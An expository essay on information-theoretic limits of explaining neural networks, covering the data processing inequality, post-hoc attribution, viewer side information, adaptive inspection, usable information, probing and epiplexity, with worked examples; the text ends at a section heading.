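Weights and input together determine everything about a computation, so an attribution map can contain no more information than they do, and it may contain far less. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) studies what a single local post-hoc explanation, which explains one output from an already trained model, reveals about how the model behaves in general.

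In their setting, a person knows that the model computes some function f from a class of possible functions F. The person sees the output f(x₀) for one input x₀ and rules out every function in F that gives a different output. The person then sees the explanation and rules out every remaining function that has a different explanation at x₀. If this step rules out at least one function, the explanation is "non-trivial".

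This is a low bar, because the functions left over might still behave in any way at all on other inputs. Günther and colleagues therefore call an explanation "informative" only if it reduces the Rademacher complexity of the remaining class. This is a measure of how well a class of functions can fit pure noise. Draw n random inputs x₁, …, xₙ and toss a coin for each to get a label σᵢ of +1 or −1. The complexity is the average, over many such draws, of the best fit in the class:

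Rₙ(F) = E[ sup over g in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ g(xᵢ) ]

If the class fits random labels equally well before and after the explanation, the explanation has not, in this sense, narrowed down the model's behavior on other inputs.

Knowing the gradient at x₀ can rule out many functions without reducing how well the remaining ones can fit random labels at other inputs. For example, suppose F contains every differentiable function with values between −1 and 1. Among those that match f(x₀), a function that fits the random labels as well as possible probably has the wrong gradient at x₀, but we can correct the gradient by changing the function only in a tiny neighborhood of x₀. The random inputs almost surely lie outside a small enough neighborhood, so the fit doesn't change.

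One might expect this to fail for explanations that draw on the model's behavior more widely. SHAP, for example, divides the difference between an output and the model's average output among the input's features. But Günther and colleagues obtain similar results for SHAP and other common methods, using decision trees, which classify an input through a series of yes-or-no questions about its features:

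| Explanation | Not informative if f could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | The gradient is limited in size and in how fast it changes |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth is limited |
| Rule that usually gives the same label | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth is limited, or the rule has no exceptions |
| Some input with a different label | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The tree's depth is limited |
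| The nearest input with a different label | (none of these classes) | Even for trees of any depth and all continuous functions |

The nearest input with a different label works so well because every closer input must have the same label as x₀. It therefore describes a whole region, as does a rule without exceptions. In practice, software usually searches for some nearby input with a different label and can't guarantee that it has found the nearest.

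Limiting the class F can also make the gradient informative. If f is known to be linear, its output and gradient at one point determine it. But if f may deviate even slightly from a straight line, in arbitrarily steep wiggles, the gradient becomes uninformative again. A developer could instead add a guarantee that the gradient changes only slowly within a stated distance of x₀, which would make it informative for any differentiable function whose gradients are limited in size.

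These results are consistent with the exclusive-or example, where the map gave 1 bit about the network because F contained only two functions and the map distinguished between them. How much an explanation reveals depends heavily on how much the viewer had already ruled out.

The negative results are also worst-case results. They treat extremely jagged functions and smooth ones alike, although a trained network may be much more likely to be smooth. Under a prior that favors smooth functions, a gradient can share mutual information with the model's behavior at nearby inputs even if it doesn't reduce the Rademacher complexity at all. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that their test shows only whether an explanation is informative, not how informative it is. They also point to accurate image classifiers with low curvature, so useful models need not be arbitrarily jagged.

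Still, someone has to establish that a particular model is smooth, because the explanation alone doesn't show it. Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions made with AI. Günther and colleagues doubt that current local explanations suit this purpose unless developers supply further information, such as a guarantee of simplicity or local stability. They add that a better presentation can't supply information the explanation lacks, which is the reasoning of the data processing inequality applied to the explanation itself.

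## What the viewer's knowledge and interaction add

Real viewers rarely satisfy the third premise, that they know nothing about T except its probabilities. A researcher looking at a heatmap usually knows which prompt produced it, has worked with similar models, and can click on a unit to see more.

Chen and Jänicke (2010), in *An Information-theoretic Framework for Visualization*, made this a general objection. They studied visualization as a whole, including pictures of medical scans and fluid flow, and counted the input data, the user's interaction, and stored knowledge (in the software or the viewer's head) as its three sources of information. They accept that the inequality holds if the input data are the only source. But they argue that "the pipeline is mostly not a Markov chain", because users influence what the software draws and designers usually know something about the raw data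 when they write the later steps.

Their paper gives the inequality as I(X;Y) ≥ I(Y;Z), where X is the raw data, Y the processed data and Z the picture. The right-hand side should be I(X;Z). The printed version is false in general. If a second clerk perfectly copied the coin record that is wrong one time in ten, I(X;Y) would be 0.53 bits but I(Y;Z) would be 1 bit. The misprint doesn't affect the objection, which is about the Markov condition.

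Chen and Jänicke are right that the condition often fails. When it does, the picture can carry more information about T than the activations A do, but only if it gains more about T from other sources than it loses from A.

### Three ways to break the chain

*An analysis of information visualisation* (Chen and Floridi, 2012) describes three ways this could happen, with an example of each. In all three, the software receives data that an earlier step computed from the original, T.

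A user can add knowledge by hand. In their example, the original data is a shop's itemized sales list for December, and the software receives only five numbers: jackets 15, trousers 18, shirts 28, ties 5 and shoes 34. The user chooses a pie chart and types the caption "proportion of sales in £ in December". The pie chart adds little for an ideal reader, who would notice that the numbers add up to 100 and suspect percentages. But the numbers don't show which month they cover, or whether they count pounds or items. If all twelve months were equally likely given the numbers, the caption would add log₂ 12 ≈ 3.6 bits about the month alone. Those bits come from the user's memory, which is a real second source of information. Because the user already knows what the caption says, it informs only other people.

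A designer can instead build knowledge into the software. In Chen and Floridi's example, the original data is a grid of 400 × 400 temperatures, and the software receives only the contour lines for −40, −20, 0, 20 and 40°C. It gives each line a color and blends the colors smoothly between neighboring lines. Chen and Floridi conclude that the colored map has more information about the grid than the contour lines do, provided the blending matches the real pattern of temperatures reasonably well.

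In Shannon's sense, the blended map contains no more information about the temperatures than the contour lines do. The blending rule is a fixed function of the lines, so any two temperature grids with the same contour lines produce the same map. Halfway between the lines for 0 and 20°C, the map might show the color for 10°C whether the actual temperature there was 3 or 17°C. The rule supplies a good guess, which may be very helpful to someone who doesn't know how temperatures vary. But an ideal reader knows the probabilities of different temperature patterns and could make an equally good guess from the lines.

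The answer changes if the designer looked at this grid first. If the designer chooses between a smooth and a stepped blending rule based on which fits the grid better, the map also depends on the grid through that choice, which can add up to 1 bit. So Chen and Jänicke's point about designers holds only for some kinds of knowledge. The theorem already assumes a reader who knows how temperatures usually behave, but not one who knows how they behaved on this grid. A developer who sets a heatmap's color range from experience with other models adds no information about this model, but one who marks a unit in red after testing it on this model may add some.

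Finally, the software can fetch more data. In the third example, the original is a simulation model with a control parameter t between 0 and 1, and the software receives the results for t = 1. It retrieves stored pictures of earlier runs at t = 0, 0.1, ..., 0.9 and highlights the parts of the new picture that differ most from them. These earlier runs are a real second source too. In the exclusive-or network with the unknown last multiplier, for example, a run on (1, 0) gives no information about the multiplier, but a stored run on (1, 1) would determine it. Chen and Floridi prefer this approach because interaction takes up people's time and building knowledge into software for each application is expensive.

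Even with retrieval, the highlighted picture can't contain more information about the simulation model than the new results and the ten stored pictures contain together. Chen and Golan (2015), in *What May Visualization Processes Optimize?*, accept the inequality only if "one encodes all possible variants of 'soft' information and knowledge" in the starting data, where "soft" means what people bring with them. They also misstate the inequality as a claim that entropy falls at each step. A layout algorithm that places dots at random can produce a picture with more entropy than the activations without adding any information about T.

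### The side-information bound

We can do what Chen and Golan describe by counting the viewer's knowledge as one of the sources. Let K be everything the viewer knows about T that didn't come through the activations. The software computes Z from A and, if the viewer is at the controls, from K as well. Anyone who has both A and K could therefore produce the picture, apart from random numbers unrelated to T. This makes T → (A,K) → (Z,K) a Markov chain, so

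I(T;Z,K) ≤ I(T;A,K)

The chain rule splits the right-hand side and gives the side-information bound:

I(T;Z,K) ≤ I(T;A) + I(T;K|A)

The last term is the information about T that the viewer's knowledge adds to the activations. A viewer with a picture can therefore know more about T than the activations contain, but by no more than this term.

Subtracting I(T;K) from both sides of the first inequality gives a fairer comparison:

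I(T;Z|K) ≤ I(T;A|K)

*The fundamental thermodynamic bounds on finite models* (2019) derives the same form by attaching one extra variable to all three links of a Markov chain. This form implies that if two viewers have the same knowledge and are both ideal readers, the one who gets the picture never gains more bits than the one who gets the activations. When an expert with a picture does better than a novice with the activations, some or all of the difference may be due to the expertise.

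Suppose a model sorts emails into class 0 and class 1, and the class is the exclusive-or of two units, A₁ and A₂. T is whether the model judged a particular email to be spam. Before training, the developers tossed a coin to decide which class would mean spam, and only the viewer knows the result, K. Then T is the exclusive-or of A₁, A₂ and K. If these are three independent fair bits, the amounts are:

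| What the viewer has | Bits about T |
|---|---|
| Both activations | 0 |
| K alone | 0 |
| A square colored by class | 0 |
| Both activations and K | 1 |
| The colored square and K | 1 |
| A heatmap of unit 1 and K | 0 |

The side-information bound allows 0 + 1 = 1 bit, and the colored square achieves it. The activations and the knowledge each provide 0 bits on their own, so the bound needs I(T;K|A) rather than I(T;K). The bit can't be attributed to the picture or the viewer alone, because neither provides any of it without the other.

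Cryptographers use the same arithmetic when they combine a message with a random key by exclusive-or, and the result reveals nothing to anyone without the key. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Data Intelligence* (Chen, 2018) compares data analysis to decryption when discussing an experiment on what viewers know. Kijmongkolchai, Abdul-Rahman and Chen (2017), in *Empirically Measuring Soft Knowledge in Visualization*, showed people eight line graphs at a time and asked them to pick the correct one. The correct graph matched three criteria: an application, such as heart recordings or share prices; a visual pattern, such as a sharp rise; and a statistic, such as a given maximum. The other seven each matched at most two. Participants first read a newspaper or magazine article with hints about the application and the pattern. The researchers took the article away before showing the graphs, so participants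 had to remember those hints, but the statistic stayed on the screen.

Chen reports that participants chose correctly 68.3% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. If the correct graph was equally likely to be in any of the eight positions, finding it took 3 bits of information. By Fano's inequality, answers this accurate must contain at least 1.2 bits of information about its position. Neither the graphs nor the hints could supply this information alone. All three kinds of knowledge helped, and Kijmongkolchai and colleagues found that knowledge of the pattern helped most. Because they designed the task so that the knowledge was both true and necessary, the result shows that people can combine knowledge with a picture, but not how often they need to.

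People who know K may also misjudge what a picture shows to people who don't. In experiments reported in *The Curse of Knowledge in Visual Data Communication* (Xiong, van Weelden and Franconeri, 2019), participants given background information found the matching pattern in a visualization more noticeable. They expected other viewers to notice it too, even after learning that those viewers didn't have the information. Interpretability researchers may make a similar mistake. A researcher who knows which class means spam can tell from the colored square whether the model judged the email to be spam, but a reader who doesn't know this gets 0 bits about that judgment from the same square.

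### Choosing how to display the activations

Much of the time, users interact with a visualization by adjusting the display, for example changing the color scale, rotating a scatterplot or sorting the units. If they make these choices independently of T and the activations, the choices add nothing to I(T;Z), although they may make the picture much easier to read. The same is true of choices that depend only on the activations, such as stretching the color scale to fit the largest value, because software could automate them.

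A setting adds information about T only if the person who chose it knew something about T that the activations don't contain. Even then, the number of options limits how much it can add. In *The Value of Interaction in Data Intelligence*, Chen (2018) calculates how much information a computer receives from a user's input. A choice among k equally likely options carries log₂ k bits, so a choice from a three-option menu carries at most 1.58 bits. If users pick the three options 20%, 70% and 10% of the time, the choice carries 1.16 bits, and if the menu has only one option, it carries none. A click anywhere on a 1920 × 1080 pixel screen with a two-button mouse can carry almost 23 bits.

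These figures are upper limits on how much someone else can learn about T from the choice, not estimates. Random clicking could use all 23 bits of capacity and still be unrelated to T. The person choosing learns nothing about T directly from the choice, because it depends on what they already knew.

### Choosing what to look at next

Choosing which unit or input to inspect brings in new activations. Chen and Golan treat the standard routine of viewing an overview and then zooming in as a way for viewers to add outside knowledge. But most of the new information comes from the detailed view they open.

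Chen and Jänicke illustrate this with made-up figures for a picture of fluid flow. A marked box in the overview has a 50% chance of containing a vortex, and the detailed view shows whether it does. The plain overview gives 0.15 bits of information about whether the vortex is there. An improved overview, in which software highlights features, gives 0.28 bits. This doesn't violate the inequality, because the software can look for features in the full data, not just in the plain overview. Zooming in then supplies the remaining 0.72 bits.

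A longer inspection works the same way. Let A₁ to Aₙ be the activations behind n successive views, and Z₁ to Zₙ the pictures of them. Let Vᵢ be everything the viewer has when view i opens: K, all earlier pictures, and the choices so far, including the choice of view i. Then

I(T;K,Z₁,…,Zₙ) ≤ I(T;K) + Σᵢ I(T;Aᵢ|Vᵢ)

The proof adds up the information one step at a time. The viewer chooses view i using only K and the earlier pictures, perhaps with some unrelated randomness, so the choice adds no information about T. The new picture can add no more than the new activations would, given what the viewer already knows. A picture that only answers a yes-or-no question adds at most 1 bit, so ten such pictures add at most 10 bits, however the viewer chooses them.

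The units a viewer inspected can't be listed afterward and treated as one fixed display, because the list depends on what the viewer saw. *Testing MAX-CUT in the Adjacency Matrix Model* (2026) addresses the same problem in property testing, the study of algorithms that check a large object by looking at a few of its entries. A bound for fixed questions doesn't necessarily apply to questions that depend on earlier answers, so the paper bounds the information in the whole record of questions and answers.

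Choosing well what to look at can greatly reduce how much a viewer needs to look at. Suppose 1,023 units form a tree, with one unit in the top row and twice as many in each row below, down to 512 in the tenth. Each activation is a fair bit that points left if it is 0 and right if it is 1. T is the route from the top that follows all ten pointers, so H(T) is 10 bits.

A viewer who can choose what to see next starts at the top unit and follows each unit to the one it points to. Each view adds exactly 1 bit, and ten views are enough to find the route. A viewer who must fix the display in advance needs all 1,023 units to be sure of finding the route, because any of them could be on it. The best fixed display of ten units shows the top three rows and three of the eight units in the fourth, which gives 1 + 1 + 1 + ⅜ = 3⅜ bits on average.

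This is as large as the gap can get for yes-or-no questions. According to *An Adaptivity Hierarchy Theorem for Property Testing* (2017), a tester who chooses q such questions one at a time never does better than one with a suitable fixed list of 2^q − 1 questions, which is 1,023 when q is ten. *Testing of Index-Invariant Properties in the Huge Object Model* (2022) proves a result of this kind using a fixed list of every question that any sequence of answers could lead to. The gap is often smaller. For properties of dense graphs, for example, the fixed list only needs to grow with the square of q.

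None of this violates the data processing inequality. The ten chosen pictures depend on T only through K and the full set of 1,023 activations, so they can't contain more information about T than K and the activations contain together. They can contain far more than one picture or ten fixed ones, which is probably what people notice when an interactive tool seems to reveal something new.

Interactive tools for machine learning rely heavily on this kind of choice. *Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics* (Xing, Beaucamp and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 184 papers from the past decade of a leading visualization conference. All the tools let users explore the data, and 90.2% let them select or focus on particular items. In 60.3% of the papers, users also took concrete action through the tool, such as changing training settings or editing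 data. If someone then retrains the model, it produces new activations, and a bound based on the old ones no longer applies. In 15.2% of the papers, the researchers reported no action, and the tools mainly helped people understand a model.

### New tests for an old label

Researchers have begun to give language models the same freedom to choose. In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to explain sparse-autoencoder features. The model starts from the ten texts that activate a feature most and proposes four explanations. It then writes a new sentence to test each explanation, checks how strongly the sentence activates the feature, and revises the explanation. The researchers compared the results with labels from Neuronpedia, a website of feature dashboards. Those labels were made with the same examples and the same language model, but in a single pass.

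The main measure was how reliably new text written from an explanation activated the feature. In layer 23 of the language model GPT-OSS-20b, this score rose from 0.12 to 0.67. In layer 11 of a smaller model, Qwen3-4b, it rose only from 0.12 to 0.23. Predictions of the feature's activations on other text improved less, and not at all in that layer of Qwen3-4b. Each figure covers just ten features. The method also does more reasoning, so the gain can't all be credited to the new activations it collects.

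For one of the features, activations on new sentences corrected the single-pass label, which was "English negative contractions using 'n't'". The feature didn't respond to test sentences with "won't" and "don't", and turned out to be specific to "can't". If the strongest examples all contained "can't", they fit both explanations equally well, so redrawing them couldn't show which was right. A viewer who considered the explanations equally likely would have gained 0 bits from a better picture of the same examples, and 1 bit from seeing the feature's activation on a single sentence with "won't".

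In *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), an agent chooses interventions as well as inputs. It can amplify a feature and see which next words the model then makes more likely. A feature might respond to words about cats but promote words like "cute". Among features for which the agent had reliable descriptions of both what activated them and what they promoted, the two differed in meaning for 70.7%. A page of top-activating examples is poor evidence about what a feature promotes, because it shows only the inputs that activate the feature.

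They also compared two starting points, scoring descriptions on how well they predicted both what activates a feature and what doesn't. Starting from Neuronpedia's examples, the agent raised the score from 82.1% to 91.4%. Starting from the feature's responses to single words in a short template, it raised the score from 72.7% to 88.5%. Further tests therefore closed most of the gap between the two starting points. The agent received this score as feedback while it worked, so some of the improvement may come from fitting the descriptions to the score.

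### When the added knowledge is false

Chen and Floridi warn that the knowledge people add to a visualization can be untrue, either by mistake or on purpose. The side-information bound does not guard against this, because mutual information measures how strongly two quantities are related, and a source that is always wrong can still be strongly related to the facts. In the spam example, suppose the viewer's note about K is always the opposite of the truth. The note and the colored square still give 1 bit about T to an ideal reader who knows this, but a viewer who trusts the note gets every email wrong.

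An unreliable note can also leave a viewer worse off than no note. Suppose the note is right half the time, so it gives 0 bits of information, but the viewer is 99% sure of it. Under the forecaster's penalty that defines entropy, this viewer's average penalty is about 3.3 bits per email, compared with 1 bit for someone who ignores the note and gives each answer a probability of 50%.

A label on a feature dashboard is a note of this kind. A viewer who treated the "n't" label as background knowledge would expect the feature to activate on "won't". When it doesn't activate, the viewer might think the model had missed the negation.

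## Information a limited reader can use

A viewer with entirely correct background knowledge can still fail to work out a fact that the activations determine, because the calculation is too hard. The fourth premise, that to "reveal" something about T means to share mutual information with it, does not account for this difficulty because it assumes an ideal reader.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced this ideal reader with a limited one. Mutual information is the drop in the best forecaster's average penalty once the forecaster sees the activations. Usable information is the same drop for a forecaster who may use only certain rules. A rule f takes the activations a and gives a probability f[a](t) to each value t of the target fact. If V is the set of permitted rules, the lowest average penalty is

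H_V(T|A) = min over f in V of E[ −log₂ f[a](t) ]

or the value the penalties approach, if no single rule is best. The usable information is then

I_V(A→T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T|A)

where H_V(T) is the lowest average penalty without the activations.

Xu and colleagues require V to include the option of ignoring the activations, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible rule, usable information equals mutual information. If V contains only linear predictions with a fixed spread of errors, usable information equals the variance in T that a linear regression explains. Usable information can also depend on which variable is predicted from which. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from their product is hard.

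### How processing can raise it

One of Xu and colleagues' examples is decryption. In RSA, a common form of encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with a public key, but decrypting it quickly takes a private key. With a toy public key, you might encrypt a message, a number from 0 to 32, by cubing it and taking the remainder after dividing by 33. The message 4 becomes 31, because 4³ = 64 = 33 + 31. An ideal reader can encrypt all 33 possible messages and find that only 4 gives 31, so the encrypted message contains exactly as much information as the original. Real keys have hundreds of digits, so this search is hopeless. If V contains the rules a person might use to judge a text, the encrypted message has about 0 bits of usable information, and decrypting it increases the usable information.

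A picture of the two-unit layer shows the same effect. A₁ and A₂ are independent fair bits, and T is whether they differ. Suppose an additive reader looks at one colored swatch for each unit, gives each swatch a score, and adds the scores to a starting value b to get a total s. The reader then estimates the probability that the units differ as 1/(1 + e^−s), which increases with s.

| (A₁, A₂) | The units | Total score |
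|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | match | b |
| (1, 1) | match | b + w₁ + w₂ |
| (0, 1) | differ | b + w₂ |
| (1, 0) | differ | b + w₁ |

The two matching cases add up to 2b + w₁ + w₂, and so do the two differing cases. Whatever scores the reader chooses, the average total, m, is therefore the same whether the units match or differ. The penalty is log₂(1 + e^−s) bits when they differ and log₂(1 + e^s) bits when they match. Both functions are convex, so totals spread around m cost at least as much on average as m itself would. The average penalty is therefore at least

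½ log₂(1 + e^−m) + ½ log₂(1 + e^m) ≥ 1 bit

which is no better than guessing with a probability of 50%. The two swatches give this reader 0 bits of usable information. The single red or blue square gives 1 bit, because the reader can assign red, which means that the units differ, a very high score and blue a very low one. The mutual information is 1 bit in both cases.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a highly nonlinear encoding of a fact can have high mutual information with that fact but contain little information that a linear reader can use. Processing can also lower usable information, as the colored square does for a reader who wants to know whether unit 1 is on.

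The same issue comes up in medical imaging, where people routinely remove noise from scans even though this can't increase a scan's mutual information with a diagnosis. In *Observer-Usable Information as a Task-specific Image Quality Metric*, Lu, Sengupta and colleagues (2025) therefore propose usable information as a measure of image quality. In simulated magnetic resonance images, usable information rose and fell with a standard measure of how well a reader separates two kinds of image, and it still showed differences when the standard measure was near its maximum. They caution that processing helps only if it suits the reader.

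### The dispute over probing

Researchers often train a probe to predict some fact from a network's activations, and they have long disagreed about how powerful the probe should be. Many preferred simple probes because they feared that a complex one might learn the task itself instead of showing what the network had encoded.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued for the most accurate probe available. If the goal is to measure mutual information, any probe's average penalty gives a lower bound:

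I(T;A) ≥ H(T) − (the probe's average penalty)

A better probe gives a tighter bound, so on this view there is no reason to handicap it.

They then used the data processing inequality to question the purpose of probing. BERT, an early language model, turns a sentence into a vector for each word. If no two sentences ever produce the same vectors, the sentence can in principle be recovered from its vectors. The vectors then contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, and no probe is needed to establish this. The assumption is plausible, and Nikolaou and colleagues later proved something similar for language models such as GPT-2.

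This account leaves out how easily a probe can extract information, and Pimentel and colleagues' own measurements suggest that this matters. In eleven languages, they trained probes to identify each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. If BERT's vector identifies the word, it can't contain less information than the fastText vector, but in six languages they estimated that it did. In Turkish, the probe had 0.36 bits of uncertainty left with BERT and only 0.23 bits with fastText. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning from a limited training set. They acknowledge that BERT might make grammar easier to extract, but they don't try to define "ease of extraction", and they cite Xu and colleagues as possibly the only existing attempt.

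*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) defines information for a reader with limited data. The reader starts with prior beliefs about how T depends on the signal, updates them on N examples, and then forecasts T. Bayesian mutual information is the reader's average penalty without the signal minus its average penalty with the signal. The penalties depend on the true values of T, so a signal that misleads the reader has negative information.

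A counterexample proves that the data processing inequality fails for this measure. Let A be a count drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean μ. The processing subtracts the mean, so Z = A − μ, and T is 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^−Z). The learner knows all these formulas but doesn't know μ.

Suppose the count A is 5 and the true mean is 3, so Z, the count minus the mean, is 2. A learner who receives Z correctly forecasts an 88% chance that T is 1. A learner who receives only A, and who considers means of 3 and 7 equally likely after seeing the count, must average 88% and 12%, and so forecasts 50%. On average, Z therefore gives the learner more information than A does. Shannon's measure is the same for both because subtracting a fixed number is reversible.

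Bayesian mutual information connects the other two measures. As data grows without limit, and under standard technical conditions, it approaches ordinary mutual information if the learner's possible beliefs include the truth. If they don't, it approaches usable information, with V as the set of rules the learner can consider.

Pimentel and Cotterell tested this on four languages, with training sets ranging from a single example to all the available data. In one comparison, they assigned vectors to words at random. These vectors identify a word as well as fastText's do, so they have the same mutual information with its part of speech. The learner needed much more data to extract that information from the random vectors, although in English they eventually came close. With very few examples, the vectors from BERT and similar models gave negative information about grammatical relations in English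 because the learner overfitted, while fastText's vectors gave positive information.

### Processing before classification

Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, ask why people clean up or encode images before classifying them. They first prove that for two classes, the ideal classifier never makes fewer errors after processing than before. They then study a classifier that has to learn from examples.

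In the model, each class is a round cloud of points in d dimensions. The clouds have spread σ and centers μ and −μ, and S = ‖μ‖²/σ² measures how well separated they are. The classifier averages N labeled examples from each class to estimate the centers, then assigns each new point to the class with the nearer estimated center. With unlimited examples, it becomes the ideal classifier. The processing projects every point onto k < d dimensions and preserves the distance between the centers.

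Before processing, the error rate is approximately

Q( √S / √( 1 + (1 + d/2S)/N + d/(4SN²) ) )

where Q(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. After processing, the formula is the same with k in place of d. Since k is smaller, the error is strictly lower for every finite N. The theorem applies to the approximation, which becomes more accurate as d and k grow, and simulations with d = 2,000 and k = 1,000 closely matched it.

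For example, with those dimensions, S = 1 and 1,000 examples per class, the formulas give an error of 24.0% before projection and 20.7% after. The ideal classifier's error is 15.9% either way. The discarded dimensions contain only noise, but without projection the trained classifier still uses them, because its estimated centers are slightly off in every dimension. Projection reduces the average squared error of each estimated center from σ²d/N to σ²k/N.

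Turgeman and Tirer also tested deep networks on noisy photographs. For CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the processing was a trained denoiser. For Mini-ImageNet, which has 100 classes, it was an encoder that turns each image into 256 numbers. These are results for the lower of two noise levels:

| Dataset and processing | Labeled images | Error without processing | Error with processing |
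|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, denoising | 1,000 | 71.1% | 63.3% |
| CIFAR-10, denoising | 5,000 | 60.4% | 49.8% |
| CIFAR-10, denoising | 35,000 | 35.8% | 33.8% |
| Mini-ImageNet, encoding | 5,000 | 80.0% | 48.7% |
| Mini-ImageNet, encoding | 50,000 | 40.1% | 36.6% |

In both cases the benefit shrank as labeled images became plentiful, as the theory predicts. However, the processing had its own training data. The denoiser was trained on 15,000 clean images that were not used to train the classifier, although a denoiser trained only on noisy images gave similar results. The encoder was trained on all the noisy images without their labels, including those whose labels the classifier didn't have. The Mini-ImageNet comparison also used a large network to classify the images and a small one to classify the encoded versions, so the processing may not account for the whole difference.

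### Epiplexity

The measures so far all start from a chosen fact T. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) instead ask how much structure a learner with limited computing time can find in a dataset X, whatever the learner later uses it for.

They consider every program P that assigns probabilities to possible datasets and runs within a time limit. The best program, P*, minimizes

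|P| + E[ log₂ 1/P(X) ]

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of bits it takes to record the data with the program's help. For the best program, these two terms separate structure from apparent randomness:

epiplexity = |P*|
time-bounded entropy = E[ log₂ 1/P*(X) ]

A long run of coin tosses has high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can assign equal probability to every outcome. A strictly alternating sequence, 010101…, has little of either. High epiplexity requires patterns that take a long program to describe and that save more bits in encoding the data than the program itself contains.

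Computation can create both time-bounded entropy, which measures apparent randomness, and epiplexity, which measures structure. A pseudorandom generator is a fixed procedure that stretches a random seed of k bits into n bits that no reasonably fast program can distinguish from coin tosses. The output has at most k bits of ordinary entropy, because the seed determines it. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output's time-bounded entropy is nearly n bits, while its epiplexity stays close to a constant.

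For an example with structure, they used cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new state from its own state and those of its two neighbors. They trained language models to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps from its starting state.

| Rule | A cell's new state | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
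| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbor | Low | Low |
| 30 | Left neighbor XOR (itself OR right neighbor) | High | Low |
| 54 | Itself XOR (left neighbor OR right neighbor) | Medium | High |

Running rule 15 for 48 steps moves the pattern 48 cells to the right, and the models learned this quickly. They made no progress on rule 30. On rule 54 they kept improving with more training, because its patterns are complex but partly predictable. In all three cases, an ideal reader who has the starting row and the rule has 0 bits of uncertainty about the result.

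These values are estimates. The simpler method, which Finzi and colleagues describe as heuristic, adds up how far a model's loss during training exceeds its final loss. A more rigorous method typically gives values several times smaller, though the two methods mostly rank similar datasets in the same order.

Running a known network on a known prompt is also a fixed computation. The activations may therefore contain structure that a person with the weights and the prompt could not have found without running the network. The way data is presented also affects how much structure can be learned from it. On a collection of chess games, models with enough computing power learned more structure when the final board came before the list of moves rather than after.

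But epiplexity is a poor measure of what a picture reveals about a particular question. Its definition doesn't include T, so a picture could be full of learnable patterns unrelated to what the viewer wants to know. Epiplexity also depends on what the learner already has. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to markets, notes that the epiplexity of simulated data can fall sharply once the learner has the simulator's code.

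### Does any of this refute the inequality?

Xu and colleagues describe usable information as "in violation of the data processing inequality". The usual defense of the theorem is that it is about mutual information, so a different quantity can't refute it. *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) accepts that processing can create information, but adds that the new information is unrelated to earlier steps in the chain. *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (2026) proves a version of the theorem for program length and compares processing to torturing a witness who knows nothing about the crime.

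As a defense of the theorem, this is correct. The theorem even limits usable information. If a reader can at least state the correct overall probabilities of T, then

I_V(Z→T) ≤ I(T;Z) ≤ I(T;A)

The first step holds because restricting the choice of rules can't lower the penalty, and the second is the data processing inequality. The usable information from the activations may be far below I(T;A), so there is often room for a picture to raise it.

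The witness comparison doesn't cover this case. The additive reader's activations are more like a witness who saw the whole crime but speaks a language the detective doesn't understand. An interpreter lets the detective learn more without adding to what the witness knows.

The blogger lydianottingham argues more boldly that these examples bring in extra information through the choice of processing function. This is right about Pimentel and Cotterell's counterexample. If μ is uncertain, both Z and T depend on it, so T → A → Z is not a Markov chain and the theorem doesn't apply. If μ is a fixed number, the chain holds, but A and Z have the same mutual information with T. The inequality seems to fail only because μ is built into the software but unknown to the learner. Under the side-information bound, μ counts as information that reached the picture without passing through the activations.

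The argument also fits much of what Turgeman and Tirer found. Their projection depends on the direction of μ, which someone has to know or learn from unlabeled data. The benefit disappears as the amount of labeled data grows, as one would expect if the processing mainly supplies knowledge that the classifier would eventually learn on its own.

With the toy key, only one of the 33 possible RSA messages encrypts to 31, and a reader can check this without understanding the message. This contradicts lydianottingham's claim that a reader who tried every decryption couldn't tell which result was the real message without knowing something about the language. An ordinary reader of a real RSA message lacks the computing power to check every possible message.

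The designer's choice of function carries at most 4 bits, because there are only 16 ways to assign one of two colors to the four combinations of two units. That is too little to explain why, over 1,000 inputs, the colored squares give the additive reader 1,000 bits of usable information and the swatches give 0. More examples wouldn't help this reader use the swatches, because no additive rule can compute the exclusive-or.

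The theorem therefore still holds, but the argument against visualizations fails if "reveal" includes making a fact usable. Whether a picture reveals more than the activations then depends on the reader, so a claim that it does should specify one. The colored square gives the additive reader 1 bit more than the swatches do, but it gives no additional information to a reader who can compare two swatches.

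More generally, processing raises usable information only when it does something the reader's own rules can't. If, for every permitted rule for reading the picture, V also contains the rule "draw the picture from the activations, then read it that way", then I_V(Z→T) can't exceed I_V(A→T). A language model that can run plotting software might meet this condition for many standard pictures. But usable information is calculated using the best rule in V, which a reader may not find. The colored square would therefore also help a reader who could compare the two swatches but didn't think to do so.

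## What people get out of visualizations of networks

It isn't unusual for readers to miss a fact they could have worked out from a picture, so formulas about permitted rules can't fully predict what people learn from it. Researchers have to test people to find out. Knowing how much the picture could have shown helps them interpret the results.

### How many bits fit in a picture

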